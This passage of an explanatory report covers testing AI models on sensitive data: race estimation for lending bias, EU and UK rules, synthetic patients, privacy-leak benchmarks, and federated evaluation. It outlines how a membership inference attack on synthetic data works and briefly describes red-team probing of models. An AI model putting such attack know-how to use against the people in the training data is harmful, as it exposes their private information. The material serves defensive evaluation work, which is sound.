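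Two lawsuits challenge the new rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs, including the companies BLDS and SolasAI, sued in Washington, D.C., in May. BLDS sells statistical analysis to clients that include banks, and SolasAI develops software, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026). Companies that help lenders test for bias stand to lose business if lenders no longer have to worry about disparate impact. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the other lawsuit in federal district court in Boston on 29 October.

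Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the Washington plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the new rule applies while the case continues. The parties will file their last briefs in January 2027. According to the blog, the case will likely reach the Supreme Court eventually, and the conservative majority may well side with the CFPB.

The final rule kept the bar on asking about race. It also restricted special purpose credit programmes, which can serve groups that would otherwise struggle to get credit and in which lenders may ask about race to check eligibility. A credit card company still can't ask most applicants about their race, and it now has less reason to estimate it. Intentional discrimination remains illegal, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, allows disparate-impact claims. But a cautious lawyer might advise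 a card company against running an optional test whose results could help someone sue it.

### Estimating race from a surname and an address

The usual workaround is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts with the racial make-up of everyone in the country who has the applicant's surname, then adjusts those probabilities for where the applicant lives:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

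The last term is the share of a racial group's members who live in that area. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the analyst multiplies the two terms for each group and then scales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group A and 40% to group B. Her neighbourhood is home to one in 1,000 members of group A (0.001) and three in 1,000 members of group B (0.003). The calculation is:

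- Group A: 0.6 × 0.001 = 0.0006
- Group B: 0.4 × 0.003 = 0.0012

The total is 0.0018, so the probability that she belongs to group A is 0.0006 / 0.0018, or one third. Her surname alone made group A more likely, but when her address is included, group B is twice as likely as group A.

The lender can then assign her to group B, or count her as one third in group A and two thirds in group B. Fractional counting keeps the uncertainty that a single label leaves out, but the estimated gap in approval rates can still be wrong.

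The probabilities come from census data. *Racial Disparities in Debt Collection* (2019) used a 2010 census list of 162,253 surnames, which covered about 90% of the population. For everyone else, an analyst has to use location or another source.

BISG also assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where they live, as *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) explains. This is often untrue. Among Asian Americans, for example, someone called Nguyen is more likely than someone called Patel to live in a Vietnamese neighbourhood. The paper's method adds data from state voter files on which surnames are common in which places.

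Medical testers can rarely use BISG on de-identified records, because HIPAA's safe harbor requires removing names and most geographic detail. But they may not need it, because race is not one of the 18 identifiers that must be removed, so the hospital can leave it in. A bank that wants to give a tester records without names or addresses has to estimate race before removing them.

### How far the estimates misstate disparities

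A method can label most people correctly and still mismeasure the gap in approval rates between groups. Suppose 900 White and 100 Black people apply for a card, and the lender approves 80% of the White applicants and 60% of the Black applicants. The true gap is 20 percentage points. BISG correctly labels 890 of the White applicants and 60 of the Black applicants, or 95% of the total. But the 930 people labelled White include 40 Black applicants, and the 70 labelled Black include 10 White applicants.

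If mislabelled applicants have the same approval rates as other members of their own group, the lender will see approval rates of 79.1% for those labelled White and 62.9% for those labelled Black. The apparent gap is 16.3 points, almost a fifth smaller than the true gap.

However, Black applicants whom BISG labels White probably live in mostly White neighbourhoods and may be richer than other Black applicants. Suppose the lender approves 75% of the 40 mislabelled applicants and 50% of the other 60. The overall approval rate for Black applicants is still 60%, but the apparent gap grows to 25.5 points, which overstates the true disparity by more than a quarter.

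Understatement seems to be more common in practice. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, explain that BISG's errors are often correlated with the outcome under study and generally make disparities look smaller. *STRATA* (2025), which presents another method of estimating race from names and places, cites a 2024 study of small-business lending by Greenwald and colleagues. They found that errors in such estimates distorted measured gaps in approval rates by up to 43%. If the largest distortion made the gap look smaller, a true gap of ten percentage points would appear as 5.7. Typical distortions may be much smaller.

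Better overall accuracy may not solve the problem. *STRATA* also describes a 2026 preprint showing that when analysts put estimated race into a regression as a category, each group's result becomes a mixture of several groups' true results. This can pull a minority group's result towards the majority's even when most labels are right. In the card example, the 40 Black applicants labelled White therefore matter more than you would expect from the 95% accuracy rate.

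McCartan and colleagues propose a correction that uses differences between surnames. Their method assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and share other recorded characteristics. If approval rates differ by surname among people who match on place and those characteristics, the method attributes the difference to race. The assumption is reasonable for many outcomes, but it could fail in lending if, for example, some surnames are more common among recent immigrants, who tend to have short credit histories.

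These errors also make it harder to tell which of two AI models is fairer, because the measured gap may be off by more for one model than for the other. A model that relies heavily on postcodes may look more biased than it is, because BISG also uses postcodes to estimate race. The lender could check this on mortgages, where it knows applicants' actual race, though its mortgage applicants may differ from its credit card applicants.

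### The EU's exception for bias testing

The GDPR restricts European lenders' use of data on racial or ethnic origin, which it treats as special category data. Guessing a borrower's origin from their surname would probably not avoid the restriction, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that data revealing sensitive information indirectly can also fall into a special category.

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has an exception for bias testing. When the Act was adopted in 2024, the exception covered only providers of "high-risk" AI systems, meaning the companies that develop them or put them on the market under their own name. High-risk systems include most models that assess consumers' creditworthiness and many medical devices that use AI. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations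 that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of all other AI systems and models.

The processing must be "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. The European Commission had proposed requiring only that it be necessary, but lawmakers restored the stricter test, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The organisation must also meet six conditions:

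1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
2. Technical measures limit reuse of the data, and the organisation applies state-of-the-art security and privacy protection, including pseudonymisation.
3. Only authorised people bound by confidentiality can see the data, and the organisation documents their access.
4. No other party receives or gains access to the data.
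5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have worked.

The amendments have been in force since 27 July 2026, and Article 4a already applies. The duties on high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and on 2 August 2028 for medical devices. Lawmakers made the exception available earlier so that developers could prepare. For systems that are not high-risk, Article 4a permits bias testing but does not require it.

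Article 4a supplements the GDPR, so an organisation still needs a lawful basis for using the data. The data may also not exist. French lenders and hospitals, for instance, generally don't record ethnic origin, and Article 4a doesn't require people to disclose it.

### Testing a medical model under Article 4a

Suppose a hospital in the Netherlands uses an AI model to detect skin cancer and suspects that it misses more tumours on dark skin. The photographs and diagnoses are health data, and the hospital may also need patients' ethnic origin. Article 4a can cover both. The hospital would first have to explain why artificial images wouldn't work. It could argue that they may not reproduce the features that confuse the model, but it would need some evidence.

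The ban on access by other parties creates a bigger problem. If the hospital has 3,000 suitable photographs and only 60 show dark skin, an error-free result on those 60 would show only that the error rate is below about 5%, by the rule of three. Combining photographs from 50 hospitals would give a larger sample, but the fourth condition appears to forbid it. Read strictly, that condition would also stop the hospital from sending the missed cases to the model's developer. The hospital might argue that a contractor working on its instructions is not another party, but Article 4a doesn't settle the question.

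The deletion rule makes it harder to check later versions of the model. Once the developer has corrected the bias, the hospital must delete the sensitive data it used under Article 4a. If an update a year later brings the bias back, the hospital can't test the model again on the photographs that first revealed it. The hospital could argue that the correction isn't complete until it has tested several updates, though a regulator might not accept an open-ended delay.

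Article 4a also covers only bias. An assistant that overlooks recently stopped drugs in every patient is dangerous but hard to call biased. To test for that flaw, the hospital would have to rely on one of the GDPR's conditions for health care, public health or research. Those conditions may also suit the skin cancer test better if the hospital needs to keep the photographs or work with others.

### Supervised testing in the United Kingdom

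British law allows more use of data about ethnicity. An organisation may process this data to monitor whether it treats groups equally, as long as it doesn't use the data to make decisions about particular people. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, also runs AI Live Testing, a programme in which firms try out AI systems with its guidance.

The FCA (2025) planned two groups of roughly five to ten firms each. The first included the banks NatWest, Monzo and Santander and the lender Gain Credit, according to Digital Watch's *FCA launches AI Live Testing for UK financial firms*. Their projects included work on debt resolution, financial advice and complaints. Advai, a technical partner, helps the firms work out how to evaluate a system, monitor it in use and manage its risks.

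The second group began testing in April 2026 and includes Barclays, Lloyds and the credit reference agency Experian. Retail Banker International (2026) reports that the tests involve real customers and that one use is giving consumers information about their credit scores. Giving this information is quite different from deciding who gets a loan, so the programme may reveal little about bias in lending decisions.

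The FCA (2026) expects the second group to finish by the end of the year and plans to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. It also promised a report on good and poor practice later in 2026. The figures it has reported so far measure firms' demand for its help more than safety. Applications to two of its other innovation services, the Regulatory Sandbox and Innovation Pathways, rose by 49% in a year. These figures don't measure whether supervised tests find errors that a firm's own tests would miss.

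The FCA also offers synthetic data through its Digital Sandbox, where firms can test early-stage products without using real customers' records. This avoids most privacy problems, but it is a weak way to discover unknown bias. An artificial borrower has an ethnicity only if someone assigned one or a program learned to generate it from real data. If the designers assume that two groups have similar incomes and credit histories, a lending model may treat both groups equally in the sandbox and still reject far more members of one group when it is used on real applicants.

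## Synthetic patients as test data

A hospital that can't share real charts may be able to give testers artificial ones, known as synthetic data. Clinicians can invent a few dozen patients by hand, or a program can generate a million. In *Synthetic Data Terminology in Official Statistics* (2026), Turner, Stoel and de Wolf trace the idea to 1993, when the statistician Donald Rubin formalised it as a safer way to give the public data on individuals. A program may reproduce typical patients well but lose the unusual combinations of characteristics that make a model fail, so safety tests could miss those failures.

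### Three ways to make a synthetic patient

Synthea, a free program, simulates patients using rules. Its programmers write a module for each condition, which works like a flow chart with probabilities. In a simplified ear infection module, a child's chance of infection depends on age. An infected child sees a doctor and then has some chance of getting an antibiotic or a painkiller. The probabilities come from public statistics, clinical guidelines and published research, so Synthea doesn't need real patients' medical records.

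*The validity of synthetic clinical data* (Chen, Chun and colleagues, 2019) compared about 1.2 million artificial Massachusetts residents, generated by the program Synthea, with published figures for real ones. Age and sex matched well, but none of the artificial patients had a complication after a hip or knee replacement, compared with 2.9% of real patients in the state. Chen and colleagues point out that Synthea mainly follows guidelines, which describe how care should go. A tester checking whether an AI assistant notices an infected hip replacement would have found no cases in this dataset. Synthea may have improved since 2019, but a rule-based program can only include complications that someone has written into it.

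Statistical generators learn from real records which values tend to occur together, then draw new patients from those patterns. One kind, a Bayesian network, splits the patterns into smaller pieces. A very simple network for cancer patients might be:

P(sex, cancer, treatment) = P(sex) × P(cancer | sex) × P(treatment | cancer)

The program draws a sex, then a cancer plausible for that sex, then a treatment plausible for that cancer. In this network, treatment depends on sex only through the type of cancer. If real men and women with the same cancer tend to get different drugs, the artificial patients won't reflect that difference.

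Language models can write the doctors' notes that Synthea and most statistical generators leave out. *Synthetic Hospital* (Park, Chen and Dettmers, 2026) describes 1,268 artificial patients built from practice questions for medical licensing exams and other public teaching material. A program joins questions about similar people who share a diagnosis, and a language model turns them into one medical history. For example, three exam questions became the history of a 58-year-old man who had a perforated appendix and septic shock, a diabetic crisis eight months later, and respiratory failure eight months after that. The team fixed the diagnoses before the language model wrote the history, so testers know the right answers, whereas a real chart contains only what clinicians noticed and wrote down.

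### Simulacrum

Simulacrum imitates the records of cancer patients held by NHS England's National Disease Registration Service. According to Health Data Insight's *Background on the Simulacrum*, the idea came from a conversation in late 2014. Matt Williams, a cancer doctor, wanted a public, anonymous version of the registry that researchers could use to write queries before asking someone to run them on the real records. Health Data Insight, a community interest company, built Simulacrum with support from the drug company AstraZeneca and the data company IQVIA.

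Health Data Insight's *Protecting patient confidentiality* explains that the company used a Bayesian network and summaries of groups of at least 50 similar patients to create the synthetic data, which anyone can download. The second version, released in April 2023, covers artificial patients diagnosed between 2016 and 2019, with details of their tumours, drugs, radiotherapy and genetic tests.

A researcher writes and tests code on these artificial patients, then asks for permission to have it run on real patients' data. According to NHS Digital's *Developing code using Simulacrum for a data release request*, an analyst at the registry runs the code and checks the results for validity and privacy before releasing them. A team at King's College London worked this way without needing direct access to patients' records, but it first had to extend Simulacrum's artificial data.

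*Leveraging Synthetic Data to Facilitate Research* (Kafatos, Levy and colleagues, 2025) looked at 18 projects that the drug company Amgen ran with this method between 2021 and 2024. Twelve needed only one session on the real data, and none needed more than three. The time from the start of coding to the final results averaged 2.3 months. These figures show that code written on artificial patients usually works on real ones with few corrections, but they don't measure whether synthetic and real data give the same results. The study also had no comparison group, and its authors worked for organisations involved in the projects.

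Simulacrum's results seem to match the real registry's well on simple questions and less well on detailed ones. NHS Digital's *Characteristics of the Simulacrum and how it can be used* says that simple analyses are quite accurate and that breast cancer patients are typically female. But Simulacrum has more men with ovarian cancer than the real registry. Some of its brain cancer patients start a course of drug treatment after they have died, an error introduced by the generator. Kafatos and colleagues expect a count of patients with one type of cancer to be closer to the real figure than a count that also specifies stage, age and gender. They gave no figures for the differences and said in 2025 that a formal evaluation was under way.

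The same arrangement could work for testing an AI model. A developer could debug the testing program on artificial patients, then have an analyst run it with the model on real ones. But the privacy rules for releasing results could obscure a rare failure. In final tables, the registry replaces every count from one to five with an asterisk. If the model gave dangerous advice about three patients, the developer would know from the asterisk only that it had failed at least once, and would need the analyst's help to find out what the patients had in common.

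### When the averages match and the details don't

Studies of other generators have found the same pattern. Kuo, Gallego and Jorm (2026), in *Synthetic but Not Realistic*, tested four kinds of generator on a group of 50,000 people. The original group was simulated, so the team knew how its variables were related. All four generators reproduced the overall distributions, but none also preserved the differences between social groups, the size of each risk factor's effect and the links between variables.

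In one test, Kuo and colleagues measured calibration, which is how well predicted risks match what happens. They calculated how far the slope of actual against predicted risk was from the ideal value of 1. For the whole population, a model trained on one generator's synthetic data was off by only 0.048, slightly better than the 0.065 for a model trained on the original data. A tester who checked only the overall figure would have missed the larger errors that appeared when the team split people into five levels of social disadvantage. Within those groups, the model trained on synthetic data was off by 0.15 to 0.35, compared with 0.04 to 0.08 for the model trained on the original data.

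Some generators reverse the link between a risk factor and death. *Synthetic Survival Data Generation for Heart Failure Prognosis Using Deep Generative Models* (2025) compared several generators on data from 12,552 patients. TabDDPM matched the real data on more individual variables than the others did, but it reversed the link between potassium and the risk of death. Two others reversed the link for chronic kidney disease. A tester who treated those records as accurate could penalise a model for correctly identifying kidney disease as a risk factor.

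Synthetic data can be much more accurate when it is generated for a specific analysis. *Can synthetic data reproduce real-world findings in epidemiology?* (2025) repeated published analyses on synthetic records. For one table about diabetes, general-purpose synthetic data scored 0.602 for how closely its confidence intervals overlapped with the real ones, where 1 is a perfect match. Data made specifically for that analysis scored 0.951. This is encouraging for testers measuring a known problem, but those looking for unknown failures can't specify which details the data should preserve.

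Language models lose details too, even when they only rewrite real notes. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) found that rewritten notes worked about as well as the originals for three prediction tasks, including hospital deaths and readmissions. But scores fell by 4% to 10% on assigning diagnosis codes from about 8,000 options. Much of the loss disappeared when the language model rewrote each note in sections, so note length probably caused much of it.

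### Differential privacy and rare failures

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can affect what a program produces. Suppose D and D′ are two sets of records that are identical except that one contains an extra record. A generator M is differentially private if, for every possible set of outputs S,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ exp(ε) × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. Adding or removing one record therefore changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of exp(ε). A smaller ε gives stronger protection. If ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.11.

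Now suppose that three patients in a hospital's records took linezolid soon after stopping fluoxetine and became dangerously ill. Removing them one at a time applies the limit three times, so together they can raise the probability of any output by at most

exp(0.1) × exp(0.1) × exp(0.1) = exp(0.3) ≈ 1.35.

If a generator trained without these patients' records would produce a dataset showing the pattern 2% of the time, one trained with them would do so at most 2.7% of the time, so testers would almost certainly miss it. Even if the pattern appeared, it would be weak evidence that the real records contained these three cases. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that they did could justifiably raise that to only about 57%.

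The table shows the largest factor by which patients with a shared pattern can raise the probability of any output, assuming one record each.

| Patients with the pattern | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 2.72 |
| 3 | 1.35 | 20.1 |
| 30 | 20.1 | About 11 trillion |

Common failures can therefore survive strong protection, but very rare ones mostly can't. Increasing ε lets the generator learn more about the three patients but doesn't guarantee that it will, and it weakens the protection for everyone else. Generating more datasets doesn't avoid the limit, because their privacy losses add up. Ten datasets with an ε of 0.1 each have a combined ε of up to 1.

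The definition also depends on what counts as a record. If each hospital visit is a separate record, ε applies to each visit, so a patient with ten visits gets much weaker protection overall. The designer can avoid this by treating each patient's whole history as one record.

Simpler privacy measures can also remove rare cases. Simulacrum's summaries combine at least 50 patients, so the three in the example would share a summary with at least 47 others. *Implementation of a National Synthetic Data Infrastructure for Privacy-Preserving Analytical Workflows* describes a Czech system that includes only the 100 most common groups of diagnoses. That is enough for developing database queries, its main purpose, but a tester couldn't use the system to study a rare disease.

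Some generators lose rare events, but the one described in *CEHR-XGPT* (2025) produced uncommon diagnoses, drugs and procedures too often. Its data could give testers more unusual patients to try, but they couldn't use it to estimate how often a failure would occur in a real hospital. They would also have to check that the rare events occurred in medically plausible combinations.

### Identifying real people from synthetic records

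Synthetic data can reveal information about the people whose records the generator learned from, even though the artificial patients have no real names. In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular person's record was in the original data. If that data covered only people with HIV, confirming that someone's record was included would reveal their diagnosis. In attribute inference, the attacker already knows some facts about a person and uses the synthetic data to guess others.

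An attacker can carry out a membership attack by imitating the generator. They need the target's record and some similar data. They train copies of the generator, some with the target's record and some without, and train another program to tell their outputs apart. They then apply that program to the published dataset. An unusual patient tends to be easier to detect because their record changes the output more.

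Stadler and colleagues tested attacks like this in 2022, using data that included hospital discharge records from Texas. They found that synthetic data either failed to prevent the attacks or lost much of its usefulness. The documentation for *riskutility*, a software package that measures disclosure risk, cites their work to warn that synthetic data doesn't automatically stop people from being singled out or linked to other records.

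The risk to privacy may be smaller in practice. Kuo and colleagues cite evidence that current generators don't reproduce real patients accurately enough for re-identification to matter much. If so, the data would be private partly because they are inaccurate, which would also make them less useful for testing.

A hospital can test synthetic records against known attacks before releasing them, but a failed attack doesn't prove that a better one would fail. According to Digital Health CRC's *De-identification techniques and Evaluation of Privacy in Synthetic Data*, synthetic data has no single accepted measure of privacy risk. Differential privacy gives a firmer guarantee. With ε of 0.1 and one record per person, an attacker who starts out 50% sure that someone was in the original data can become at most about 52.5% sure by studying the synthetic records.

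### Whether HIPAA and the GDPR apply

Neither HIPAA nor the GDPR has a separate category for synthetic data, so the legal position depends mainly on how the records were made and whether they reveal anything about a real person. Synthetic Hospital used teaching material and no protected health information, so it raises few privacy questions. A generator trained on real charts raises the questions of whether the hospital may use the charts for training and whether it may share the output.

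Under NHS guidance in the United Kingdom, creating synthetic data from confidential patient information is subject to data protection law and the duty of confidence, but the output is subject to neither if it contains none of the real data and nobody can identify a person from it. A hospital that gave a company its charts to build a generator would therefore need a legal basis, just as the Royal Free needed one to send records to DeepMind, even if the company planned to publish only synthetic records.

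HIPAA makes the first step easier by letting a hospital use PHI to create de-identified data without asking the patients, or have a business associate do so if their contract allows it. If the output could still contain information about real patients, it has to meet one of HIPAA's de-identification standards. Safe harbor is awkward to apply because an admission date in the output may be artificial, or it may be a real one from a chart the generator has memorised. Expert determination seems more suitable, because the expert can test the dataset with attacks and judge whether the remaining risk is very small.

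Under the GDPR, training the generator counts as processing health data, so the hospital needs the same legal grounds as for any other use of its charts. To share the artificial records freely, it must also be able to show that they are anonymous. The trained generator needs similar care, because the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, said in 2024 that AI models trained on personal data can't always be considered anonymous.

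Privacy rules can make synthetic data least helpful for rare patients, where testers need it most. A dataset that closely reproduces a rare patient's history tests a model better but is harder to defend as anonymous.

### Invented secrets for testing privacy leaks

Invented data work well for testing whether a model reveals private information, because the tester knows exactly which details are secret. In Guan and colleagues' MedPriv-Bench, an AI program writes each medical question so that the invented details in the case report help answer it. Most of the details are sensitive facts, such as mental illness or poverty, rather than names or record numbers. Another program writes a reference answer that is useful but discreet.

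The team then counted how often models' answers revealed at least one invented detail. GPT-5-nano did so in 70.2% of cases, and in 54.6% when the team instructed it to protect privacy. Qwen 3.6 did so in about 86% of cases with or without the instruction. Limiting answers to 100 words cut GPT-5-nano's rate further, from 54.6% to 14.8%, while the quality of its answers fell only from 4.88 to 4.53 out of 5.

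The team also tried a form of differential privacy that adds randomness to the model's choice of words. For one small medical model, it reduced the share of secrets revealed from 72.8% to 20.5%, but lowered answer quality from 3.87 to 3.03. Training the same model on discreet answers reduced the share to 38.9% and raised quality to 4.25.

The exact rates are uncertain because a program counted the leaks. In a sample of answers from seven models, the program found leaks in 63.7%, while human reviewers found them in 47.3%. Some disclosures may also not be leaks. In one of the paper's examples, the answer mentions that the patient lives in a car and can't refrigerate injections. A doctor choosing a treatment needs to know that, although a receptionist arranging a follow-up appointment may not.

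Hospitals could also use invented patients to test for memorisation, which MedPriv-Bench doesn't measure. A hospital could add notes about a few invented patients to the real notes it uses to train a model, then check whether the model repeats their details. Those details wouldn't expose a real person, but the hospital would still need permission to train on the real notes.

### Artificial patients for testing clinical judgement

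Clinical judgement is harder to test this way because the artificial patient has to be difficult for the same reasons as a real one. Park and colleagues' Synthetic Hospital is a promising attempt. They asked ten models to list a patient's diagnoses after reading records from several visits. The score combined the share of true diagnoses that a model found with the share of its listed diagnoses that were correct, and gave more weight to severe conditions. The best model scored 0.73 out of 1, about the same as the average of seven physicians on a matched set of patients. The best physician scored 0.89. When summarising charts, the best model missed roughly half the important findings.

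Physicians who tried to tell the synthetic records from real charts were right only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But a record that looks real to a physician can still lack the flaws that would lead a model to make errors. *Patient-Zero* (2025), a paper on another set of artificial patients, reports that physicians thought a person had written 60.7% of the artificial records and 75% of the real ones. It attributes the other 25% to the real records' "inherent flaws". The artificial records were also rated more complete than the real ones, which is a disadvantage in a safety test because a missing allergy or an outdated medicine list may be what causes the error.

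Synthetic Hospital's exam questions also have known answers and usually contain the clues needed to reach them. Its mix of diseases deliberately does not match how common each one is in the population, so its scores, like those on HealthBench Professional, are not error rates.

A hospital choosing between models may care more about whether the best model on artificial patients is also the best on real ones than about the scores themselves. There is little direct evidence on this in medicine, but studies in other fields suggest caution. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) tested systems that look up documents before answering. Search settings ranked in much the same order on synthetic questions as on human-written ones, as long as the underlying model stayed the same. Synthetic questions were much less reliable for ranking different models. One possible reason is that GPT-4o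 wrote the questions and may have had an advantage in answering them.

*Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) found a similar advantage for search systems built on the same model that generated the test. A hospital should therefore avoid comparing models on synthetic patients generated by one of them. The paper also found that systems of all kinds tended to score higher on synthetic queries than on real ones, although the two sets of rankings still agreed moderately to strongly.

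Even a high correlation between two rankings can hide an important mistake. Researchers often use Spearman's correlation, which for *n* models without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's positions in the two rankings. Suppose a hospital tests ten models, and the artificial patients swap the best with the third best but put the rest in the right order. The sum of d² is 2² + 2² = 8, so ρ is 1 − 48/990, or about 0.95. That looks like excellent agreement, but the hospital would buy the third-best model. Swapping the eighth and tenth models would give the same correlation and do no harm, because the hospital wouldn't buy either of them.

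## Federated evaluation: sending the model to the hospitals

A hospital can let testers use its real records without giving them copies. In federated evaluation, each hospital runs the same model on its own records and returns only the results. The Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge used this method in 2022 to test 41 models at 32 institutions. Its organisers learned where the models did badly, but they often couldn't see the scans that might have explained why. The European Health Data Space, which opens for this kind of work in 2029, will instead let approved testers read the records but not take them away.

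### How MedPerf works

The FeTS organisers ran their tests with MedPerf, an open platform from the non-profit MLCommons. Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues (2023), in *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf*, describe the process, which has five main steps:

1. **Agree on a task.** A committee, which may include clinicians, regulators and patients' representatives, decides which patients to include, how experts should label their records and how to score the models.
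2. **Package the software.** Developers put each program in a container, a bundle of everything it needs to run on a different computer. One container prepares the data, another holds the model and a third calculates the scores.
3. **Prepare the records.** Each hospital labels its records, converts them to the agreed format and checks them for corrupted data.
4. **Run the model.** The hospital downloads the model, reviews it, approves it and runs it on its own computers. The scoring program compares the model's output with the experts' labels.
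5. **Return the scores.** The hospital looks at the results and decides whether to upload them. The central server stores no patients' records.

Keeping the records at the hospital doesn't change the purpose of the test, so a hospital that joins a benchmark meant to inform everyone is probably still doing research under HIPAA. Scores are much easier to share than records, because an error rate for 1,000 patients doesn't normally identify any of them.

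The method also leaves the hospital with a lot of work. Karargyris and colleagues report that hospitals usually want a data agreement before they share records, and that negotiating one can take several months. They hope standard terms will shorten the negotiations for federated tests. But the hospital still has to label the records, and the developer may gain more from the test than the hospital does.

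Preparing charts may be harder than preparing scans. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026) points out that MedPerf has no complete system for translating between hospitals' data formats and terms, so each benchmark needs its own preparation program. If one hospital records a stopped drug as "discontinued" and another deletes it from the active list, the program has to handle both.

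Federated evaluation also works best with models that a hospital can download. Karargyris and colleagues suggest that MedPerf could test models available only through a company's servers, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, if the container held a program that contacts those servers. Patient data would then leave the hospital, and the hospital would need a suitable contract with the company. If the company sent its model to the hospital instead, it would risk the hospital copying it.

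### The brain tumour challenge

*OpenFL* describes the 2021 FeTS challenge as the first computational challenge on federated learning. The challenge covered both training and evaluation, and its subject was glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. A model receives four types of MRI scan of a patient's head and outlines three regions: the part that brightens after an injection of contrast dye, the tumour core, and the whole tumour with the swelling around it.

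*Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the larger 2022 round. Participants could train their models on 1,251 public cases. Five teams entered the evaluation task, and the organisers added 36 models from an earlier competition called BraTS. The test set had 2,625 cases, more than four times as many as the BraTS test set. They came from 32 institutions on six continents, 24 of which had supplied no training data.

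The main measure was the Dice score, which compares the model's outline with an expert's:

Dice = 2 × overlap / (model's volume + expert's volume)

A score of 1 means the outlines match exactly, and 0 means they don't overlap at all. Suppose a patient has one tumour of 95 cubic centimetres and another of 5. A model that outlines the large one perfectly but misses the small one still scores 2 × 95 / (95 + 100), or 0.97. The challenge also measured the distance between the two outlines, which is more sensitive to local mistakes like this.

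The top-ranked model's median score was above 0.9 at most institutions, while experts who outline the same tumours agree with each other at about 0.83 on average. But the models did noticeably worse at several institutions. The top model failed on individual patients even at institutions that had supplied training cases, so unfamiliar scanners or patients can't explain every failure.

Scores varied much more between institutions than between the best models at the same institution. A hospital choosing a model could therefore learn more by testing a leading model on its own scans than by comparing small differences in the overall ranking.

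The expert outlines may have favoured some models. Three existing AI models produced the initial outlines for institutions in the FeTS network, and each institution's own experts then corrected them. If an expert left a mistake uncorrected, a new model that made the same mistake would have scored well.

### Practical failures

Setting up the software at every site took several weeks, even though the organisers had tried it at a few sites first. When something broke, they couldn't log in to inspect it and had to rely on log files, emails and video calls. Zenk and colleagues identify communication as a main bottleneck. Computing time was a smaller problem. Running all 41 models on 100 patients took 86 hours on one reference graphics processor, or about 75 seconds per model and patient.

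Some hospitals' IT departments didn't allow Docker, the container software that participants used, so the organisers converted the entries to another format. Several sites then had trouble running converted BraTS models on their graphics processors. Five institutions completed only some of the tests, and the organisers left four institutions out of the ranking because too many results were missing.

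The labels had errors too. After the challenge, 16 institutions were able to share the labels for 1,201 patients with the organisers. One organiser inspected them and found major errors in 125 cases (10.4%), including empty or very inaccurate outlines and duplicate scans. The organisers excluded these cases from the final analysis, but this didn't change the results significantly.

These errors make low scores hard to interpret. When the organisers sorted cases by the winning BraTS model's score, the lowest fifth contained 54.4% of the major label errors. Among 1,201 patients, that would be about 68 errors in 240 cases, so more than a quarter of the model's apparent worst failures had seriously wrong labels. A tester who received only the scores would have attributed all of these low scores to the model.

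Such a network is also hard to maintain, because hospitals change their staff, hardware and software. *Validation of open-source deep learning segmentation tools for automated glioma volumetry* reports that six teams took part in the 2024 challenge, which used the BraTS collection's 570 test cases. The best method had mean Dice scores of 0.73 to 0.76 for the three regions. These scores aren't directly comparable with the 2022 medians, because the challenges used different test cases and a few very bad outlines lower a mean more than a median.

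### What a total hides

Federated evaluation can hide a dangerous result if the organisers publish only a total. Suppose three hospitals test the same model:

| Hospital | Cases | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| B | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| C | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| All three | 2,050 | 50 | 2.4% |

The pooled error rate of 2.4% is close to the rate at the two large hospitals, but the model is wrong ten times as often at Hospital C as it is at those two. This is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the true rate at Hospital C were 2%, the probability of at least ten errors in 50 cases would be about one in 20 million. The true rate there is probably between 10% and 34%, a wide range because there are so few cases.

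Giving each hospital equal weight helps a little. The average is then (2% + 2% + 20%) / 3, or 8%, which would at least prompt questions, though it matches none of the three hospitals' rates. FeTS weighted institutions equally when ranking the models so that large sites wouldn't dominate.

It is better to publish each hospital's rate and number of cases. Zenk and colleagues did this but identified the hospitals by number instead of name. Anonymity protects a hospital from embarrassment over a poor result that may be the model's fault, but another hospital with similar scanners or patients can't tell that the result applies to it.

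A hospital's own rate can hide a problem in the same way. All 20 errors at Hospital A could be among 40 patients on kidney dialysis, for whom the model would be wrong half the time. The scoring program could report dialysis patients separately, but only if someone requested this before the test. Results for smaller groups may also reveal more about individual patients.

### Why red teams need the cases

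A red team uses each wrong answer to choose its next question. But in federated evaluation, the testers have to write the whole test in advance, and each change may need another round of packaging and approval. They may learn only that the model failed on ten patients, with no details about those patients.

Federated evaluation is good for measuring a suspected fault at many hospitals but poor for discovering one. In the linezolid example, a hospital could report that the assistant missed three dangerous drug interactions, but the testers wouldn't know that all three patients had recently stopped the second drug. If they already suspected that the assistant missed interactions with recently stopped drugs, they could have the scoring program count errors separately for drugs stopped in the past two months.

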